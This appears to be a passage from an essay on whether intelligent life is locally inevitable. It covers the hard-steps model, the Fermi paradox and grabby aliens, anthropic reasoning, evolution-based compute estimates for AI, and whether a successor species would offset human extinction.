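| Hypothesis | What astronomers should find on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
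| The origin of life is a hard step | Few or no biosignatures |
| Life starts easily, but oxygenic photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard | Many planets with life but no oxygen in the air, and few or none with oxygen |
| There are no hard steps | All the main stages of Earth's atmosphere, with more oxygen on older planets |

Watson expects that astronomers will "almost certainly" not find oxygen-rich living planets, and suggests that detecting oxygen or ozone might falsify the hard-steps model. But oxygen can build up without life, for example when a planet loses large amounts of hydrogen to space. Finding methane as well would greatly strengthen the case for life, because the two gases react with each other and something must keep replenishing them.

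A survey that found no oxygen would also be informative. Suppose astronomers found life on 50 old Earth-like planets but oxygen on none of them. If half of such planets developed oxygen-rich air, the chance of that result would be less than one in a quadrillion. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 60 percent. The result would be strong evidence against the model with no hard steps, but it would hardly help astronomers tell whether the chance of a planet developing oxygen-rich air was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

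Astronomers are already trying to study the atmospheres of Earth-sized planets around small red stars. Donoghue and colleagues note that oxygenic photosynthesis would be harder to evolve under the dim, red light of these stars. A lack of oxygen there would therefore be weaker evidence about planets around stars like the Sun.

Even finding many oxygen-rich planets would mainly show that the first two candidates on the list were not hard steps. Astronomers can't tell from oxygen whether a planet has eukaryotes, animals or technological life. Testing whether the last step was hard requires searching for technosignatures, signs of technology that astronomers could detect from a distance. Mills and colleagues expect technosignatures to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there are no hard steps.

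## What the absence of visible aliens adds

No search has yet found signs of alien technology. If intelligence were locally inevitable, the galaxy should have produced billions of technological species, most of them before ours, because the Sun formed fairly late. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where they all were. The lack of detections tests two claims together, that intelligence is common and that at least a few intelligent species spread or send signals in ways we could notice from here.

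### From a lifeless planet to a settled galaxy

The astrophysicist Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 answered Fermi's question by arguing that no other technological species has ever arisen in our galaxy, because one would have reached us by now. Tipler considered probes that would each travel to a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time a technological species would need to spread through the galaxy at between 1 and 100 million years. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, which is a hundred times longer than even the slowest of these expansions would take.

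That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because silence limits only the product of a chain of probabilities. Take the ten billion suitable planets used earlier. Suppose that life, complex cells, animals and technology each have an even chance of following from the step before, and that one civilization in a thousand starts a lasting, visible expansion:

10,000,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 625,000 expansions

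We see no aliens, so at least one of these factors must be far smaller. In 1998 Hanson gave the name Great Filter to whatever makes a lifeless planet unlikely to produce a civilization that spreads through space. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) lists Hanson's nine steps, from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion". Humanity is at the eighth step.

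If each civilization independently has probability q of starting such an expansion, the probability of seeing none is about e^(−Npq). The table shows how small q must be for that probability to reach even 5 percent.

| Chance of intelligence on each planet (p) | Expected civilizations | Largest q that leaves a 5% chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000,000,000 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 10^-6 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
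| 10^-9 | 10 | 3 in 10 |
| 10^-10 | 1 | Any value |

We could not distinguish a p of 0.9 from a p of one in a million by our existence alone, but we might by the absence of visible aliens. If one civilization in a million expands, the chance of seeing no aliens is 99 percent when p is one in a million and practically zero when p is 0.9. Someone who thinks intelligence is locally inevitable must therefore explain why almost none of the nine billion civilizations implied by a p of 0.9 has spread.

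### Why a crowded galaxy might look empty

There are many possible explanations. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that no civilization can sustain exponential growth for long. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, proposes that species which advertise themselves tend to get wiped out, and that others may keep quiet out of fear. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that aliens might have deliberately bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. Geoffrey Landis suggested in 1998 that settlement could spread unevenly and leave large gaps. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without producing signs we would recognize, so the absence of a visible frontier is weaker evidence than it seems.

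Most of these explanations have to apply to almost every civilization. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) notes that the self-destruction of 99 percent of civilizations would hardly help explain why we see none. If there were nine billion, 90 million would be left. Jason Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that every civilization makes the same choice.

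A barrier that all civilizations share is a better explanation, because it needs no coincidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that physics or engineering makes interstellar travel impossible. Silence then has a probability of at least 10 percent even if p is 0.9, so it can't favour rare intelligence over common intelligence by more than 10 to 1. But if you still believe intelligence is common given the silence, you should be nearly certain that the barrier exists.

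The failure to detect alien radio signals is much weaker evidence than the absence of alien settlers. According to Sandberg and colleagues, astronomers could detect the radiation humanity typically emits only within about 60 light years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate how likely we were to have received a signal. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilization can send and receive signals. Extinctions can push a planet back to an earlier stage. They assume that we have been listening for 65 years and could detect any Space Age civilization within 500 light years. They draw the other values at random from ranges they describe as arbitrary, with the average Space Age lasting between 10 and 10,000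 years. If 60 percent of stars have a habitable planet, the median probability of contact is below 42 percent. It falls below 6 percent if planets typically take about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did.

These figures can be low even if intelligence is common. In one example, Spahn and Teufl base the average lengths of the stages before the Space Age on Earth's history, and assume that a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average and that each stage has a 10 percent chance of a setback. Under these assumptions, about 85 percent of habitable planets around Sun-like stars reach the Space Age within 10 billion years. Yet the probability of contact within 500 light years is only 23 percent, because few civilizations are active at the right time.

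 The model leaves out settlement altogether, so it answers the question about signals but not the one Hart and Tipler asked.

### Honest uncertainty about the factors

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the absence of visible aliens seems paradoxical mainly because people use a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligence at each star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of it having none would be 3.7 × 10^-44. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together.

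They then use ranges meant to reflect what scientists know. The rate at which life starts is by far the most uncertain, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Before taking silence into account, they find a 52 percent probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Different kinds of silence change these figures by very different amounts.

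| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

In the last row, the median share of planets on which life starts also falls from 64 percent to about 3 × 10^-38. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, and that the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence about whether humanity will survive.

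This result depends on the paper letting the probability that life begins vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude while assuming that at least one civilization in a hundred becomes detectable. Seeing no aliens therefore lowers the estimated probability that life begins, because that estimate has the most room to fall. The paper acknowledges that the conclusion could change if the chance of becoming detectable were also extremely uncertain, as it would be for anyone who takes a shared barrier seriously.

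Baak and Snoek object that the estimates ignore humanity's existence. Their lower limit sharply cuts the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe, but it reduces the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy only from 48 to 32 percent.

### Nobody like us in settled places

The strongest evidence in the table, that aliens never settled Earth, is also subject to a selection effect. If settlers had reached Earth a billion years ago and put it to use, humans would probably never have evolved. Observers like us would therefore find themselves on unsettled planets no matter how much of the universe others had settled. For someone who accepts SSA, the fact that Earth is unsettled is then nearly as uninformative as the fact that it is inhabited, unless settlers usually leave room for new species to evolve.

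Distant regions are different, because we could see settlers there before they reached us. Suppose a civilization began expanding t years ago at speed s. We can see it if it started within the distance light travels in t years, and its settlers are already here if it started within the distance they travel in that time. Comparing the two spheres gives:

share of visible starting points from which settlers would already be here = (s/c)^3

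If aliens expand at a tenth of the speed of light, only one in a thousand of the expansions we could see would already have reached us, so an empty sky is good evidence against such expansions. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, 73 percent would already have reached us and prevented us from evolving.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model based on this selection effect. In the model, civilizations are either quiet or "grabby". Grabby civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet each other. The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of a new one rises with time. Hard steps determine the third.

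The model is meant to explain why we are early. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, and hard steps make intelligence much more likely on planets that last longer. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and habitable planets that last less than 50 billion years. But no species like ours could evolve once grabby civilizations had taken all the space, so any such species would have to appear before then.

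Hanson and colleagues estimate how often grabby civilizations arise by treating our date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. They then infer from the absence of visible aliens that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

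We should expect another civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilizations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to 1. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to 1, even if quiet civilizations last a million years. Anyone who gives humanity a good chance of spreading, and thinks other civilizations are similar, should therefore expect that no other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy.

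The grabby aliens model provides no independent evidence against local inevitability, because it assumes hard steps. Without hard steps, much of the puzzle about our early arrival disappears. The model's results also depend on the rule for reasoning about our existence. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, finds that the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives high confidence that other grabby civilizations exist, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) leans towards humanity being alone.

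### A universe that fills quickly

Kipping's June 2026 paper, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the original argument to the whole universe without assuming hard steps. Its model's only inputs are the rate at which expansions start in each galaxy, their speed and the earliest time they could begin. An expansion must stop new observers from evolving wherever it passes, but it need not be visible.

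Even very rare expansions would fill most of space. If they could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, one per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. At either speed, a rate ten times higher would fill 99.9 percent of the universe.

Kipping finds that SSA draws little from this, since an infinite universe would always have some unfilled gaps where observers could ask the question. SIA does better. If λ is the rate at which expansions start, the filled share is 1 − e^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and starting time. If the number of species like ours also rises in proportion to λ, then:

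observers like us ∝ λ × e^(−kλ)

This weight is largest when kλ is 1 and 63 percent of the universe is full. A rate ten times lower gets about a quarter as much weight, and a rate ten times higher gets only about a thousandth. For the slower expansions, the favoured rate is roughly one expanding civilization for every 700,000 galaxies. If each galaxy had ten billion suitable planets and every civilization expanded, p would be about one in seven quadrillion, even under the rule that most favours common intelligence.

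Kipping reaches this result by tying the number of species to the number of expansions. If the chance that a civilization expands can vary separately, SIA can also favor hypotheses with many observers in which intelligence is common and expansion is extremely rare.

### A filter that lies ahead

In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a 2010 summary of her thesis, Katja Grace explains that SIA favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, which means that the steps before it were easy. But we see no aliens, so the whole chain of steps to a visible civilization must still be improbable, and the difficulty must lie after our stage.

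Suppose silence requires p × q to be one in ten billion, and p is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between that value and 1. With this prior, SIA again makes every value of p equally likely, so there is a 90 percent chance that p exceeds 0.1. If it does, fewer than one civilization in a billion expands. SIA, the rule that most favours common intelligence, therefore also predicts that almost no civilization at our stage will expand.

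FNC generally gives the same results as SIA. SSA also favours a filter ahead of us if the reference class includes our successors, for the same reason that it leads to the doomsday argument, but other reference classes give different results.

Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the usual doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News*, he responded to Grace by drastically raising his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival. *Beware Future Filters* explains why even a small remaining part of the filter would matter. Suppose only one star in 10^20 gets through the whole filter. If a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, still lies ahead, that is a factor of 100, and humanity has a 1 percent chance of starting an expansion.

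A filter ahead of us need not mean extinction. Hanson allows that our descendants might always stop anyone from leaving, and a shared physical barrier would have the same effect. Specific disasters are poor candidates because they would have to stop nearly every civilization. Dougan proposes falling birth rates, and forecasts that fewer than 10,000 people will remain soon after the year 3000 if women have 1.35 children on average. But a single group that kept having large families could reverse the decline, so falling birth rates could be the filter only if almost no other inhabited planet had such a reversal.

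Grace's argument also assumes that other civilizations have had time to expand. If intelligence became possible everywhere only recently, the galaxy could contain many species at our stage and no filter ahead of them. SIA favours that possibility too, but the astronomical evidence fits it poorly. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth, so rocky planets existed long before ours.

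A more important dispute concerns how improbable expansion could be. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* assumes that at least one civilization in 10,000 sends probes to other galaxies. It compares universes with one civilization per 10^10, 10^20 and 10^30 stars. The absence of visible aliens nearly rules out the first, which would put a trillion civilizations in the observable universe. SIA favours one per 10^20 stars over one per 10^30 by ten billion to 1, so intelligence turns out to be as common as the absence of visible aliens allows. That still means only about 100 civilizations in the observable universe, so intelligence would be far from locally inevitable.

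The result depends mostly on the assumption about probes. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that expansion is impossible and that one star in ten produces a civilization. SIA favours this hypothesis over one civilization per 10^20 stars by a factor of 10^19, so it still ends up ahead by about ten billion to 1. This is the presumptuous philosopher problem again, and anyone who finds the result absurd has a reason to doubt SIA as well as the conclusion about expansion.

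The simulated people considered earlier can reverse the result. A civilization that spread across many galaxies might run a trillion of them for every person who lived at our stage in a universe where nobody expanded. SIA would then favour worlds where some civilizations expand, by about a trillion to 1, and the empty sky we see would probably be part of a simulation.

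## From evolved minds to built ones

Some people use the evolution of intelligence to argue that engineers can build it too. In a 1976 passage quoted by Shulman and Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people built aircraft, so natural intelligence should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

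In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives the argument two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, we can probably do it "before long", meaning within centuries. Evolution has no foresight, so people, who can plan, should be much faster.

Moravec's comparison does not account for the selection effect. Observers could exist even if flight, like echolocation, had never evolved, so finding flight on Earth is evidence that it is not very hard to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth is not evidence of the same kind, because observers have to be intelligent and would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet however hard that was.

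Chalmers acknowledges that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck". He therefore rewords the argument's first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which he takes to exclude extraordinary luck. This change makes it easier to conclude that engineers can succeed, but our existence no longer establishes the premise, because observers would also exist on a planet where evolution had been extraordinarily lucky.

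### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that evolution produced intelligence, which suggests that building it is not too difficult. The second is that people could repeat evolution on a computer, using programs that vary and select candidate designs.

| Step | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
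|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| 2 | If it did, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution | The same |
| 3 | If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will before long be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, the natural selection that produced us |
| 4 | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long | None |
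| Conclusion | Engineers will before long produce human-level machine intelligence | Evolutionary algorithms will before long produce human-level intelligence |

The selection effect threatens step 2 in both arguments, because a species that evolved under Hard Intelligence could make the same arguments. SIA makes step 2 almost certain. Under SSA, step 2 has to rest on evidence such as the intelligence of octopuses and the timing of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom call this support mixed and perhaps moderate.

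However, SIA may count against very advanced AI. It tends to place the Great Filter after our stage, and Shulman and Bostrom cite Katja Grace's point that advanced AI should be better than humans at overcoming barriers to interstellar travel. If almost no civilization gets past those barriers, AI that powerful is less likely. They add that the possibility of simulated observers may make this point moot.

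Step 3 of the argument from problem difficulty also needs evidence about engineers, which evolution can't supply. People disagreed from the start about what engineers could do. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubts that the field's ideas were good enough. It suggests that even a billion times the day's processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary, might not have produced human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since good engineers might solve problems that blind evolution could not.

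### The cost of replaying evolution

Shulman and Bostrom test step 3 of the argument from evolutionary algorithms by estimating how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in a year. They leave out earlier evolution because engineers can skip much of it. For example, a computer runs on electricity, so engineers don't have to recreate the chemistry that powers cells.

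They count neurons because an evolutionary algorithm has to test each candidate, which for intelligence probably means simulating how a brain develops, learns and thinks. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons, and a further factor of ten allows for all other animals. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than life:

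speed needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per second for each neuron

The last factor depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for each neuron | Speed needed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple model of one neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic model | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
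| Model with many separate parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^31 would take about 100 years, 10^34 about 120 years and 10^44 nearly 190 years.

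Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could select directly for reasoning and make the tests steadily harder. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knows. But the estimate omits the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would be enormous if the virtual world had to be physically realistic. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds.

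The estimate also assumes that simulating one planet is enough. If simple nervous systems lead to human-level intelligence on only one planet in a million, engineers would need a million faithful replays of Earth on average to get one success, or three million for a 95 percent chance of at least one. With the very simple neuron model, running a million replays in one year would raise the speed needed from 10^37 to 10^43 operations per second. If the chance were one in 10^1000, no plausible reduction in computation would make up the difference.

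Luck adds to the effort of replaying evolution only if it came after the replay's starting point. If the origin of life took extraordinary luck, that doesn't matter to an engineer who starts with working neurons. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman therefore treats early hard steps as less relevant to AI design, with one important exception. If the ancestor we share with octopuses happened to have an unusually good nervous system design, engineers who started with a more ordinary one would have to find that improvement themselves.

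### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra (2020) used a similar estimate as part of a forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take, with 2020 methods, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Six comparisons with biology gave very different answers. A comparison with the learning a human brain does by age 32 gave a median of about 10^27 operations, before an adjustment for what companies could already afford. The largest figure came from the evolution anchor, the computation done by all animal brains since neurons first evolved.

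For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

This is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are in operations per second. Spread over a year, it comes to about 3 × 10^33 per second, slightly below the corrected lower end of their range.

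Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent and thought there was about a 90 percent chance that this much computation or less would be enough. One reason was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 operations, less than a second's worth of evolution by this measure. If engineers had been no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

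The anchor, too, counts the computation on only one planet. In the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil pointed out that we would ask how much computation intelligence takes only on a planet where it had evolved. If that much computation usually fails to produce intelligence, we have to multiply the estimate by the number of planets needed to produce it once.

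*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, attributes to John Schulman the reply that one long run is much more useful than many short ones. If a planet becomes uninhabitable after life there has completed nine of ten hard steps, all nine are lost. A computer could keep the simulation running until the tenth step occurs.

Erdil then used the hard-steps model to estimate the saving. He put the chance of success on each planet at one in 10^20, based on the grabby aliens model. With n hard steps, the chance of success grows roughly as the nth power of the time available, so with ten steps, allowing 100 times as long makes success about 10^20 times as likely. The table gives a slightly more exact calculation for equally hard steps.

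| Hard steps to repeat | How many times longer one run must be for an even chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 2 | 10^10 |
| 5 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 200 |

The correction is therefore small only if there are many hard steps and the chance of one in 10^20 is about right. Erdil acknowledges that an infinite universe sets no lower limit on that chance.

Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that selection effects either leave the anchor at 10^41 or raise it to as much as 10^47. The anchor would stay at 10^41 if everything important to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, because hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart on average. But the timing evidence allows one hard step in that period. If that step was language, an engineer who started with ape-like brains would have one hard step left, and extra running time helps least in that case.

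Other uncertainties are at least as large. Simulating every atom in living things and their surroundings would take 10^60 operations, according to one estimate collected by Ahuja and Schmidt. Their own estimate sets an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40, based on the energy Earth receives from the Sun and how efficiently a human body could turn it into computation.

### What engineers have done since

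Nobody has replayed evolution on anything like this scale. A hundred million chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need about 30 billion years to perform 10^41 operations. Engineers instead trained neural networks on huge collections of human writing, code and images, then rewarded them for succeeding at tasks. By late 2026 these systems were proving new theorems in research mathematics and completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

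These results are direct evidence that people can build machines that do research and engineering, and they don't depend on any premise about evolution. The evolutionary argument reached a true conclusion, but that doesn't show that its premises are true. Step 2 could still be false, and engineers never did what step 3 of the argument from evolutionary algorithms requires. The evolution anchor holds up better because it was mainly used as an upper limit. When a commenter on Erdil's post objected that the anchor failed to account for the success of deep learning, Erdil replied that an upper limit is not a central estimate.

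AI progress is much weaker evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Its strength depends on how much more likely engineers would be to succeed if intelligence was easy to evolve than if it was hard. The difference is probably modest, because the engineers began with advantages that evolution lacked. They were already intelligent and could look for designs that worked. They also had an enormous record of what other intelligent beings had said and done, whereas our ancestors had to develop language without anything to read. Cotra reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on 300 billion fragments of text, about as much as a person could read in 3,200 years.

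Different things are also easy for engineers than for evolution. Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilization. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* parodies the assumption that a task must be equally hard for both. Its imaginary sceptic suggests that, since evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, people may have to breed flying machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes.

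Neural networks have improved steadily with more data and computation, which counts somewhat against one part of Hard Intelligence, the claim that workable designs for intelligence are rare. But a design that learns well from human text might be useless to an animal that has to find food and has no text to learn from. If the AI engineers' success were twice as probable under Non-hard Intelligence as under Hard Intelligence, someone who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence, while someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against it should still think it 500 to 1 against. The value of p also depends on how easily life and complex cells arise, and neural networks are not evidence about either.

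An artificial system that evolved without human designs or data would be much better evidence. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) considers how long evolution would take on average to produce human-like intelligence, since chance may have made it unusually fast or slow on Earth. The answer would help researchers decide how primitive the first organisms in a digital experiment should be. If many simulated populations began with simple nervous systems, researchers could count the failures, as Lenski's team did with its twelve flasks. The result would apply to Earth only if the simulated world selected for intelligence about as strongly as nature does.

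Inferences from evolved minds to artificial ones face similar problems. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that our species' 300,000-year record is too short to show that general intelligence is an advantage in the long run, and draws lessons from this for AI. But it acknowledges that artificial systems differ from organisms in materials, energy needs and reproduction, and that designers might avoid the problems of biological intelligence.

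### Feasible, but not therefore inevitable

A technology is feasible if people could build it with enough effort and resources. Whether and when they build it also depends on their choices. Airlines began flying passengers faster than sound in 1976 and stopped in 2003, although it was still feasible.

Chalmers builds this distinction into his conclusion that AI will arrive "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of desire to build them, or deliberate prevention. Like the added conditions in claims about planets, this condition makes the claim more likely to be true. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that machines able to do everything humans can are feasible this century and, if they are, a 70 percent chance that no defeater stops them. The chance that someone builds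 them is then only 63 percent.

Shulman and Bostrom grant a similar assumption without argument. They need it in step 4 of the argument from problem difficulty, to get from what engineers could do to what engineers will do.

The case for inevitability is stronger when many groups could build the same thing. If each of ten groups has a 20 percent chance of building it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. But the at-least-one formula can mislead here, as it can for planets, because the chances may not be independent. A treaty, a war or a shared technical obstacle could affect all ten groups at once.

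Even after a technology exists, people have to decide whether to use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt those machines. Some of that 69-year gap may come from question wording, which can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

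Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how their estimates would change under different choices about investment, strategy and diplomacy. A government told only that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether its actions could change that figure.

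## Can a claim of inevitability support a strategy?

The main strategic use of a claim of inevitability is the replacement argument. If humans died out, another species might evolve, build its own science and technology, and have a future as valuable as ours would have been. Someone who thinks intelligence is inevitable has reason to expect this. Human extinction would then be a smaller loss than it seems, and governments and charities might do better to spend their money on problems other than preventing it.

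Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10^14 people are still to be born and their lives are good on average, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. The same cut would be worth less if humanity were likely to have a successor.

### How much a successor would make up for

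Let V be the value of humanity's future, q the chance that a successor species replaces us, and w the value of the successor's future as a fraction of ours. If we go extinct, we lose V but can expect to get back q × w × V, so:

loss from extinction = V(1 − qw)

When q is 0.9 and w is 1, a tenth of the loss remains, so a project that was a thousand times more valuable than its rivals would still be a hundred times more valuable. The table applies the formula to the estimate that Kruus quotes.

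| qw | Share of the loss that remains | Value of a cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000,000 lives |
| 0.5 | 50% | 500,000 lives |
| 0.9 | 10% | 100,000 lives |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10,000 lives |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 lives |

Cutting the loss a thousandfold therefore requires qw to be at least 0.999. Unless the successor's future would be better than ours, q and w must each be at least that high. Doubt about the argument itself makes this threshold very hard to reach. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that a successor is guaranteed, but think there is a 1 percent chance that you have misunderstood evolution and none will ever come. Your overall q is then 0.99, and you can't cut the loss by more than a factor of 100. Averaging over your uncertainty is correct here because the expected loss is linear in q, unlike in the at-least-one formula, where averaging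 over estimates of p gave the wrong answer.

The formula also leaves out the more than eight billion people alive today. A successor that evolved in 50 million years would not help them. Even if qw were exactly 1, cutting the risk of extinction this century by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average.

Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, proposed an early version of the comparison using three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction for good (h), that new intelligent life evolves if they don't (q), and that the new species then avoids its own extinction (s). Tonn reasons that human extinction would be preferable only if q × s were greater than h, and concludes that humans are the best bet for life on Earth.

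This test makes extinction look better than it is, because a successor could also follow us if we failed later. Suppose h is 0.3, q is 0.9 and s is 0.5. Since q × s is 0.45, Tonn's test favours extinction now. But if humans carry on, the chance that some species from Earth lasts is:

h + (1 − h) × q × s = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615

That is higher than 0.45, and the advantage always equals h(1 − qs), which can't be negative. Tonn's test is correct only if a later human failure would also destroy every possible successor. Losing control of advanced AI might do this, for example, so how humans fail can matter as much as whether they fail.

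### Why q is not p

The per-planet probability p is for a young planet. Re-evolution would start with most of the necessary steps complete, since Earth already has complex cells, plenty of oxygen and many clever animals, but it would also have much less time. Its probability can therefore be very different from p.

If life hardly ever begins but animals with brains nearly always develop technology within 100 million years, p is tiny and q is close to 1. But p can also be high and q low. In the earlier example of a hundred steps that each take 44 million years on average, about 97 percent of planets produce intelligence in time. If a catastrophe on Earth undid the last 30 of those steps, repeating them would take about 1.3 billion years on average, and the chance of finishing within the next 0.9 billion years would be about 3 percent.

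Estimates of the time left for complex life range from about 0.5 to 1.8 billion years. A longer future for Earth raises q both by giving a successor more time and by making our own arrival look less late, which suggests fewer hard steps in our past. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) also links a longer future to fewer hard steps.

The table treats the evolution of a new technological species as a single random event and shows q for different average waits.

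| Average wait | 0.5 billion years left | 0.9 billion years left | 1.8 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million years | 99.995% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 200 million years | 92% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 billion years | 39% | 59% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 5% | 9% | 16% |

For q to exceed 0.999 with 0.9 billion years left, the average wait has to be less than about 130 million years. Our own history doesn't show that the wait is this short. Humans appeared 66 million years after an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs, but that recovery is part of a successful run, like the locks that all opened within the hour. However rarely mammals develop technology after such an impact, any species that asks about it will find that its own ancestors did.

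Our arrival date is slight evidence against an average wait as short as 130 million years. We appeared about 0.4 billion years into an oxygen-rich period of about 1.3 billion. That date is 2.7 times as likely with an average wait of 390 million years, which makes q about 0.9, as with one of 130 million. It is twice as likely with a wait of 10 billion years as with one of 130 million. The date therefore doesn't support near-certainty, and it doesn't rule out a very low q.

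SIA doesn't justify near-certainty either. With a log-uniform prior, it makes p equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If q had the same distribution, its average would be 0.5, and a successor would make up for half the loss on average.

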